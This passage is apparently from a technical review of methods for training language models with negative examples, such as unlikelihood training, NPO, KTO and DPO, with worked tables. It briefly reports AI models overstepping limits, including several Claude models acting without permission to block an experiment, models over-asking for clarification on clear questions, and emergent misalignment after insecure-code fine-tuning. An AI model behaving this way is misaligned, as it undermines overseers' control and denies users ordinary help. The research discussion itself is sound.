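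Rules that appear in the documents but not in the demonstrations carry over less reliably. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of their charter's seven clauses and tested compliance with the other two. The charter documents raised it from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

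In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, fine-tuning made the models less likely to follow the rules that no demonstration used. A learner that treats missing examples as evidence against a rule would behave this way, but here the examples were missing because of how the dataset was designed, and their absence did not indicate what the developer wanted.

It is also unclear how long the effect of such documents lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that it survived reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training favours those that score well. But their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects tended to disappear when later training taught the model to reason.

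### Using the model's own good answers

A model sometimes behaves well on a simple prompt but fails when the user adds something irrelevant. In sycophancy, for example, a model may answer a factual question correctly but agree with a wrong answer if the user says they favour it. The model's correct answer to the prompt without the user's opinion can then serve as a demonstration.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had each model answer plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user suggested a wrong one. They compared these fresh targets, which the model wrote just before training, with stale targets from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. They also tried DPO, training the model to prefer its answer to the plain question over its answer to the same question with the user's suggestion added.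 The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | No training | SFT, stale targets | DPO | SFT, fresh targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% |

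Fresh targets beat DPO on four of the five models, so adding the model's bad answer as a negative usually made the result worse. DPO was clearly better only on the smallest model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO increased sycophancy, possibly because this model already resisted most wrong suggestions, so many pairs may have contrasted two correct answers. SPIN has the same problem when the model's own sample is as good as the demonstration.

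The age of the targets also mattered. On a general knowledge test without user suggestions, training on stale targets reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent, while training on fresh ones reduced it only to 89.1. Training responses that show the right attitude to a user's opinion can still teach a capable model to answer like a weaker one.

Fresh targets can only spread behaviour that the model already has. The method trains the model to give two different prompts the same answer, which teaches it what to ignore but not which answer is right. If the model gets the plain question wrong, training teaches it to repeat the mistake whatever the user says.

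### When narrow examples spread too far

Generalisation can also make behaviour worse. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on computer code with security flaws and found that it then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that flawed code fits both a narrow rule about programming and a broad rule about harming the user, and the model learns the broad one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that such training erodes the alignment a model learned earlier.

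The effects of narrow bad examples can spread widely, but 10,000 narrow good ones did little for Claude Sonnet 4. The familiarity of the examples may again explain the difference. A well-behaved model rarely writes deliberately flawed code, so each example changes it a lot, whereas the transcripts of Claude declining shortcuts showed what it already did most of the time.

Even sensible demonstrations can teach too broad a rule. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?", which is a form of false rejection. The training data covered vague requests but included too few clear ones. Adding demonstrations of direct answers to clear questions could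 correct this without negative examples.

### Whether better positives can replace negatives

The case for replacing bad examples with good ones is strongest where a model already understands what good conduct requires. Claude could write thoughtful ethical advice when instructed to, so fine-tuning only had to make this its usual behaviour. Google DeepMind also compared SFT with training on preference pairs. In each pair, the rejected response came from a model that had not been instructed to show the desired trait. The team used a bounded variant of DPO because ordinary DPO mainly lowered the probability of the rejected responses. Training on pairs sometimes gave slightly better results, but not consistently, and it was harder to keep stable. The team concluded that the benefit of including bad examples did not justify the added difficulty.

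The opposing view is that richer good examples only move the gap to situations that nobody has tested yet. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. However, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures from a wider search. In one simulated laboratory, several recent Claude models sometimes acted without permission to block or alter an experiment they objected to, although they told the team. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, so their rates do not measure how common such behaviour is in normal use, but their results show that a model with a perfect score on one test can still behave badly in other situations.

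This evidence does not show that negative examples would have closed the gap. Models from other developers failed in the same laboratory, and negative examples, like positive ones, come from particular situations and have to generalise to others. The released Claude models are also not a clean test of positive-only data, because their training includes reinforcement learning, which compares better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning can generalise widely too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the areas they had trained on.

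For broad matters of conduct, then, the choice of situations and the quality of the reasons seem to matter more than whether the data include negative examples. Near misses are harder, because a model that considers A and C equally likely could explain either equally fluently, and asking it to rewrite its answer would not show which is true. Someone who knows the physics has to supply the correction. They can state it in a demonstration, but only for mistakes they anticipate, whereas a sample from the model shows a mistake it actually makes.

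## Lowering the probability of bad outputs without a paired good one

If someone has marked an answer as wrong, a developer can train the model to give it less often, even if nobody has written a better one. However, the mark doesn't determine which other responses become more likely, and training too strongly against the answer can ruin the model. A developer can also train the model on bad text labeled as bad, then ask it for text with the opposite label.

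### A penalty that fades

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed adding this term to the training loss:

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the bad output. The term is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches one.

To find its effect on the logits, take a single choice between candidates whose logits can move independently. The loss rises by 1/(1 − p) for each unit of p. Softmax raises p by p(1 − p) for each unit of the bad output's own logit, and lowers it by p·pⱼ for each unit of another candidate's logit. Multiplying these rates shows that a step of size η changes the logits by

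−ηp for the bad output and +ηp·pⱼ/(1 − p) for every other candidate j.

The downward push is proportional to p, so it shrinks as the bad output becomes rare. Every other logit rises in proportion to its candidate's current probability. The table shows one step of size 1 in the blue sky example, with C as the bad output, alongside one step of SFT on A and one step that combines the two.

| | Before | SFT on A | Unlikelihood on C | Both |
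|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| B (good, never shown) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| C (near miss) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| D (plainly bad) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| E (gibberish) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Validity | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Diversity | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Unlikelihood training on C makes B more likely, whereas SFT on A makes B less likely. Unlikelihood training also makes D more likely, even though D is a bad answer too. About a sixth of the probability that C loses goes to D and E. The label on C contains no information about D, and the penalty redistributes C's lost probability according to how likely the other answers already were. Training with both losses lowers C's probability more than either loss does alone.

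### Penalising a sentence word by word

In practice the penalty applies to tokens, and most tokens in a near miss are fine. Suppose the model in the example chooses between "blue" and "red" after "Air scatters", with both equally likely. If the penalty applies only to "red", one step raises A from 0.30 to 0.44, lowers C to 0.16 and leaves D unchanged.

If it applies to "Air" as well, C falls further, to 0.11, but A also falls slightly, to 0.29, and D rises from 0.15 to 0.22. The correct answer loses probability because it shares its opening with the wrong one. A developer who knows only that the sentence is bad can therefore correct the model less precisely than one who knows which word is wrong.

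### Repetition, copying and contradiction

Welleck and colleagues developed the method to stop models from repeating themselves. When a model they trained in the usual way on Wikipedia continued a sentence about the languages in a song, it wrote "Spanish, Italian, Spanish, Italian" and then "Portuguese" over and over. Repetition is convenient to study because a program can find it without human labels.

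They applied the penalty in two ways. The token-level version penalises every word that has already appeared in the text, except the word that actually comes next. This is a crude way to label bad words, since many of them would also be acceptable continuations. The sequence-level version has the model write its own continuation, then penalises the tokens in repeated phrases. The table gives the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicate an earlier one, when the model always chooses the most likely next word.

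| Training | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.2% |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% |
| Standard training, then sequence-level penalty | 13.7% |
| Token-level penalty, then sequence-level penalty | 5.8% |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.6% |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. Human judges preferred the combined method's continuations to those from standard training in 82 per cent of comparisons.

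Penalising tokens at random also reduced repetition, though less than targeting repeats. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the tokens the model wrote, repetition fell from 42.9 to 25.3 per cent, compared with a fall to 13.0 per cent when they penalised actual repeats. The random selection still included many repeats because so much of the model's output was repetitive.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the penalty to other faults in conversation. One of their experiments shows the problem with D in a real model, where suppressing one fault made another more common. On conversations about Wikipedia articles, penalising the copying of earlier text cut copied phrases from 44.1 to 22.9 per cent, but phrases that the model repeated within its own reply rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per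 cent. Penalising both faults brought repetition down to 0.9 per cent, with copying at 31.3 per cent.

Contradictions are harder, because they often share most of their words with a consistent reply, as when a speaker who has just said they don't like running says "I love running". After standard training, the model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one in only 18 per cent of test cases. Li and colleagues then trained it on about 110,000 contradictory replies with the unlikelihood loss and on consistent ones with the usual loss. The figure rose to 78 per cent, and to 70 per cent in a harder test with whole conversations.

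This is good evidence that negative examples can separate sentences that SFT confuses. But the test used contradictions of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't show that the model learned to avoid contradiction in general. There was also some false rejection, as replies that followed from the earlier statement but had not appeared with it in a real conversation became less likely.

Negative examples can also come from a deliberately bad model. Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, used a simple program that chooses each word based on the previous two and produces fluent nonsense. Language models trained only on real text assigned this nonsense increasing probability for much of their training, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Adding a penalty almost identical to unlikelihood reduced subject-verb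 agreement errors by up to 46 per cent on the hardest cases. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, suggested rewarding the model for good text instead when bad samples may be hard to construct, as with toxicity, but they tested this only on repetition.

### When the push does not fade

A simpler way to discourage a bad output is to reverse SFT and increase the loss on it. This method, gradient ascent, changes the logits by

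−η(1 − p) for the bad output and +ηpⱼ for every other candidate j.

Unlikelihood training makes the same changes as gradient ascent, multiplied by p/(1 − p), so its push fades as the bad output becomes less likely. When p is 0.01, an unlikelihood step of size 1 lowers the bad output's logit by 0.01, while a gradient ascent step of the same size lowers it by 0.99. Gradient ascent pushes harder as the output's probability falls, approaching its maximum as that probability nears zero, so training never finishes.

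In the blue sky example, this would do little harm beyond concentrating probability on the most likely alternatives, because C's logit could keep falling without directly affecting the other logits. But in a real network, each update changes weights that every response depends on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent soon destroyed a model's general abilities and left it writing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can prevent it, but the right time to stop varied between cases without a clear pattern.

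Their aim was unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), takes the DPO loss and drops the chosen response:

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β).

Here p is the current probability of the bad response, p_ref is its probability before this training, and β is a positive setting. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

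W = 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ = p/p_ref.

At the start ρ is 1, so W is 1 and NPO's updates are as large as gradient ascent's. As the response becomes less likely, W falls towards zero. With β at 0.1, W is 0.67 once the response is a thousand times less likely, and 0.18 once it is ten billion times less likely. In a 100-token response, each token needs to lose only about a fifth of its probability to produce that ten-billion-fold drop. As β approaches zero, W stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

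The unlikelihood penalty is weak whenever a token is improbable, while NPO's is weak only after training has made the response less probable than it was. NPO can therefore needlessly penalize a response the model would never have given, but it can also keep penalizing a sentence whose individual words were all fairly improbable.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower limit, which gradient ascent lacks. Zhang and colleagues show that in a simple classifier, NPO moves the parameters away from their starting point more slowly than gradient ascent does. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

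"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tests NPO on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A seven-billion-parameter model was first trained on the whole set and then trained to forget part of it. A method passed if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about the forgotten authors from those of a model never trained on them. When the model had to forget a tenth of the data, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining data passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With more weight on the remaining data, this combination could make the model forget 90 per cent of the set.

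The added SFT protected what the model was supposed to keep and, up to a point, also improved forgetting, probably because it preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the specific facts. But the model gave fluent, wrong answers to questions about the forgotten authors, which counts as success in unlearning but would be false acceptance in a chatbot. Training the model to say "I don't know" instead caused the opposite error, because it began giving that answer to common-sense questions too.

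### Bad answers from people, better ones from the model

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, used human labels only for bad answers because they distrusted the answers labelled good. In safety datasets, the preferred answer is often only slightly less harmful than the rejected one, so training towards it can teach harmful content. They argue that people can identify a bad answer more reliably than a good one.

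Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), contrasts each labelled bad answer with several samples from the model. For one prompt, the loss is

−log σ((β/K) Σᵢ log(p(yᵢ)/p_ref(yᵢ)) − α log(p(y_bad)/p_ref(y_bad))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the yᵢ are K of the model's own samples, and α and β set the strength of each side. Training raises the average log-probability of the samples relative to that of the bad answer. SPIN does the reverse and rejects the model's samples. Averaging over eleven samples reduces the damage if one of them happens to be bad.

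Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, on about 14,000 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. Reward models scored its responses for harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better).

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Gradient ascent on labelled bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| Labelled bad answers alone, with an NPO-style loss | −0.91 | −13.49 |
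| SFT on the model's own samples | −1.44 | −13.53 |
| DPO, own samples against labelled bad answers | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D²O, own samples against labelled bad answers | −4.27 | −13.17 |
| D²O, without moral instructions during sampling | 1.09 | −12.45 |

Good examples alone and bad examples alone each reduced harmfulness, but using both reduced it much more. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 38.6 to 27.0 per cent, while the two methods that used both kinds of example left it unchanged.

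While sampling, Duan and colleagues gave the model instructions, including moral ones, that made its answers less harmful and more varied. Without these instructions, nearly all the benefit disappeared, as the last row shows. The human labels covered only bad answers, but the instructed samples served as good examples, much like the responses that Kutasov and colleagues later sampled with a temporary instruction. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on the contrast between good and bad answers than for training on bad answers alone. Some reinforcement learning does train only on a model's failures, but those failures come from its own recent attempts.

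D²O also made the model less helpful by this measure. The scores do not show whether the model refused harmless requests more often or gave less useful answers.

### One label at a time

Users often approve or disapprove of a single answer without seeing an alternative. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses, learns from such labels. It first measures how much training has changed a response's log-probability:

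r = log(p/p_ref).

It then compares r with z₀, an estimate of how much the model has changed in general. The loss is

λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for a good response and λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a bad one,

where λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of example counts. A good response has to gain more than the baseline, and a bad one has to gain less or fall.

KTO estimates its baseline, z₀, by pairing each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the same batch. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT makes such mismatched answers more likely. If training makes every answer in the dataset more likely after every prompt, z₀ rises too, so the loss for good responses hardly improves. But z₀ only adjusts the comparison and doesn't directly lower the probability of the mismatched answers.

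KTO pushes down the probability of a bad response most strongly when r equals z₀. The push weakens if the response has already become much less likely. It also weakens if the response has become much more likely, on the assumption that a label so at odds with the model's behaviour may be a mistake. This protects against errors in the data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may ignore difficult examples that the model needs. A near miss could be one of them if training on similar good answers has made it much more likely.

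The researchers compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest gain was in school mathematics problems, where one model's accuracy was 39.0 per cent after SFT. Further training raised it to 40.0 per cent with DPO and 53.5 per cent with KTO. KTO also worked when most of the bad examples no longer had a counterpart. With a seven-billion-parameter model, they discarded 90 per cent of the good examples and gave each remaining good one about 13 times as much weight as each bad one. KTO still did better than DPO.

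These results show that good and bad examples don't have to answer the same prompt, but they don't show that training can do without good examples. On most benchmarks, KTO worked best when the total weight of the good examples was 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more weight where avoiding harm matters most, such as when preventing toxic text.

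Splitting pairs also turns relative judgements into absolute ones. KTO would treat the chosen answer about ketchup as good, although it was only the better of two bad ones. Labels that users give to single answers avoid this problem. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and notes that KTO works well with unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

### Keeping bad text and labelling it

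All of these methods push bad outputs down. Conditional training instead teaches the model to predict them, but only after a marker that means "bad". Good text follows a different marker, and the developer adds that marker whenever the model is in use. If the model learns the labelled text perfectly, its probability for a response y to a prompt x becomes

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) × p(good | x, y) / p(good | x).

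In the blue sky example, correct labels would give A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40. False acceptance would fall to zero, and diversity would stay at 0.98 because the good responses keep their original proportions. SFT on A and unlikelihood training on C cannot do this, because each uses information about only one response. But if the labeller mistook C for a good answer, A would get 0.375, B 0.25 and C 0.375, and validity would be only about 0.63.

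Removing all the bad text and training on the rest would have the same ideal result, so any advantage of keeping the bad text must come from how real models learn. Bad text still contains grammar and facts, and predicting it may help a model recognise what makes it bad.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared the options in models with 124 million parameters, each pretrained from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. Automatic scorers labelled each sentence or line of code for one of three faults: toxicity, personal information or poor programming style. The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training.

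Filtering, which removes the documents with the worst scores, was competitive and gave the best programming style. But on two of the three tasks it made the model's output differ most from that of GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers used as a standard of general ability. The results of unlikelihood training varied most. It was the best method for resisting attempts to provoke toxic text, but it did little to reduce personal information and gave the least protection when an attacker tried to extract it.

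Conditional training did not make the models safe against such attacks. As the attacker refined its prompts over ten rounds, the scores for bad content kept rising, though they stayed well below those of a model with standard pretraining. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Korbak and colleagues report that adding markers to only part of the pretraining data reduced toxicity in Google's much larger PaLM 2.

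The markers seem to work less well when they are introduced late in training. Conditional pretraining reduced personal information in outputs more than standard pretraining followed by conditional fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used half of all the data. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that both behaviour and ability got worse during the first 100 million tokens after the markers were introduced, more text than most fine-tuning uses. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found conditional fine-tuning clearly weaker than DPO in models with 13 billion parameters or more.

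Ordinary words can replace the special markers. Chain of hindsight, which Hao Liu, Carmelo Sferrazza and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2023, uses training texts that can contain a worse and a better answer to the same prompt, each introduced by a phrase that describes its quality. After training, the developer includes the phrase for a good answer in the prompt. A pretrained model has already learned what such phrases mean, so it doesn't have to learn a new symbol.

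Kenneth Li and colleagues tested unlabelled bad text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They added toxic forum posts to the pretraining data of models with about a billion parameters. The resulting models wrote more toxic text at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly. This made it possible to remove the toxicity by adjusting the models' internal activity during use, with less damage to other abilities. The added posts improved behaviour only when combined with this adjustment.

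Toxic language suits all of these labelling methods because a classifier can usually detect it from the words alone, but labelling A and C correctly requires knowledge of which colour of light air scatters more.

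## Preference pairs: learning a direction instead of a target

A preference pair only ranks one response above another, so training on pairs gives a model a direction to change in without specifying where to stop. The model's responses can therefore become better than every example in its data, but they can also go further in that direction than the developer wanted.

### From comparisons to scores

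People who compare the same two responses often disagree. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, allows for this by giving each response a hidden score r, its reward, and making preferences a matter of probability:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where, as before, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Only the difference matters. Subtracting 100 from both scores changes nothing, so no value of r separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

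A reward model estimates the score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x. Its training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref).

Here p is the distribution of the model in training and p_ref that of the reference model, usually a frozen copy from the end of SFT. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the trained model's own responses, and it measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The setting β controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the model would put all its probability on whatever the reward model scores highest, even if that score is a mistake.

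Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives the solution step by step:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a reward model scored A and B at 2 in the blue sky example and everything else at 0. With β at 1, validity would rise from 0.50 to 0.88 and diversity would stay at 0.98. A reward model can thus make B more likely although no pair contains it, provided it has learned why A beats C and not merely a taste for sentences worded like A.

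### Removing the reward model

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(p*(y | x)/p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of p* gives the DPO loss:

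−log σ(β log(p(y_c | x)/p_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(p(y_r | x)/p_ref(y_r | x))).

Each term inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The reference model provides the baseline, so a high initial probability does not in itself increase a response's reward.

Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight

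βw, where w = σ(implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c).

At the start, w is one half. It shrinks as the model ranks the chosen response further above the rejected one, and grows if the model ranks the rejected one higher.

### One step on "A preferred to C"

Suppose an annotator prefers A to C, and β and the step size are both 1. The logit of A rises by 0.5 and that of C falls by 0.5. The logits of B, D and E don't change, because raising the log-probability of A pushes them down and lowering the log-probability of C pushes them up by the same amounts.

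| | Before | SFT on A | DPO on "A preferred to C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| B (good, never shown) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| C (near miss) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| D (plainly bad) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| E (gibberish) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Validity | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Diversity | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Both steps leave A about 2.7 times as likely as C, but SFT cuts B's probability by 30 per cent and DPO cuts it by only 7 per cent. DPO also cuts D's probability by only 7 per cent, so B and D keep their ratio of four to three. The pair contains no information about B or D, and DPO reduces false rejection here only by leaving other bad answers almost unchanged as well.

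The pair also doesn't show that A is acceptable. Suppose the annotator had compared C with D and reasonably preferred C, which at least mentions the scattering of light. The same step would raise C from 0.30 to 0.44 and lower validity from 0.50 to 0.44. Real datasets contain many such pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) could rank only 18 to 24 per cent of its pairs by checking them against the correct answers, and in most of the others both responses were wrong. A purely relative signal can also leave out a quality that both responses lack. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) uses this to explain why DPO gave a model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

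### What limits how far the model moves

The loss on "A preferred to C" has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap between the two widens. The weight w drops from 0.50 to 0.27 after the first step and keeps shrinking, which slows the movement but doesn't stop it. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

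Disagreement between annotators creates a stopping point. If they prefer A to C in 80 per cent of comparisons, the opposing pushes balance when the implicit rewards also give A an 80 per cent chance of being preferred. The odds of A over C are then 4^(1/β) times what they were in the reference model. That factor is 4 when β is 1 and about a million when β is 0.1, a common setting, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

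Most datasets contain only one verdict on each pair, in which case the penalty built into the derivation sets no limit for that pair. Conflict with other pairs that involve the same weights holds the model back, as do practical choices such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A variant, identity preference optimization, sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap between the two log-probability changes and penalises any departure from it. With β at 0.1, training would stop once the odds of A over C had grown by a factor of about 148. The developer sets this limit by choosing β, and it has no connection with the edge of the acceptable set.

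Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe where DPO ends up if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions:

p_DPO ∝ p_ref × (p_chosen/p_rejected)^(1/β).

Suppose bulleted lists appear in 60 per cent of the chosen responses, 40 per cent of the rejected ones and 60 per cent of the reference model's own, and the responses differ in nothing else. SFT on the chosen responses would leave the rate at 60 per cent, because it copies how often a feature occurs among the good examples. DPO would amplify the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, raising the rate to 77 per cent with β at 1 and to 99.98 per cent with β at 0.1.

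Pan and colleagues use their formula to argue, more cautiously, that the quality of the chosen responses largely limits what DPO can achieve. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to p_chosen, which is also the optimum for SFT. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

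### Preferring weak responses to weaker ones

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite view, that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than its own. They started with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on what was left, either with DPO on the pairs or with SFT on the chosen responses. In a further experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller model in the same family. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

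| Model and data | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak over weaker | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Llama 8B, weak over weaker | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama 8B, own responses over Llama 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

The losses from SFT are larger than the gains from DPO, and gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points would mean little by themselves. They are more convincing because reversing the labels turned a gain into a loss, so preference training alone does not explain the improvement.

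The effect was far larger in an artificial test with a single measurable feature, the number of sections with a bold heading. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per response.

| Training | Bold sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
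| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training on pairs that preferred three sections to two made the model turn nearly every word into a heading. Two controls show that the difference within the pairs caused this. The model went down to 1.1 sections when the preference was reversed, fewer than in any of its examples, and hardly changed when both examples in a pair had the same number of sections.

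Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of sections. By that measure, every example was worse than what the model already produced, and imitating the examples made the model worse, but comparing them made it much better. They read this as a remarkable success, which it would be if more sections really were better.

The same results would be very bad for a developer who wanted about three sections. SFT on three sections brought the model closer to three, while DPO took it from 5.9 to 81.1, even though every chosen response had exactly three. None of the pairs showed that a response could have too many sections. To set an upper limit, the developer would also need pairs in which a response with three sections was chosen over one with, say, nine. SFT can also overshoot its examples, as it did when the model wrote 24.6 sections after training on nine, but its error was much smaller.

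This experiment also shows that the theory of Pan and colleagues leaves out generalisation between responses. According to one of their theorems, DPO does not change the probability of a good response that never appears in the comparisons. But responses in a real network share weights, so a change that favours three headings over two also favours responses with eighty. This generalisation allows DPO to improve on its examples, but also to overshoot them.

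### Matching a recipe with stronger teachers

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Tülu 3 had learned from preference pairs for about 271,000 prompts. Models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote many of the responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. The simplified recipe used the same prompts and the same eight-billion-parameter starting model, but Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no judge scored them.

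The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The simplified recipe raised this to 63.4 and the original Tülu 3 data to 63.0. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model scored only 45.8. GPT-4o judged the larger model's response better in 80.5 per cent of cases. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9.

The quality of the chosen responses still mattered up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they were about as good as the starting model's own. Results also improved as the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. This levelling off may explain part of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues, since making rejected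 responses worse would have little effect if the gap was already wide enough.

Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and a 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. All these models are much stronger than the model being trained, so DPO lowered the probability of responses worth imitating.

A mathematical model shows why the difference between two poor teachers can be useful. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, the parameters form a direction in space, and in this setup accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training moves the student along the difference between the stronger teacher's direction and the weaker one's. Because the stronger teacher's direction is closer to the true one, this difference points partly towards the true direction, however bad both teachers are. The rest of the difference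 is error, but in a space with many dimensions it seldom lines up with the student's own errors. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs would help if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

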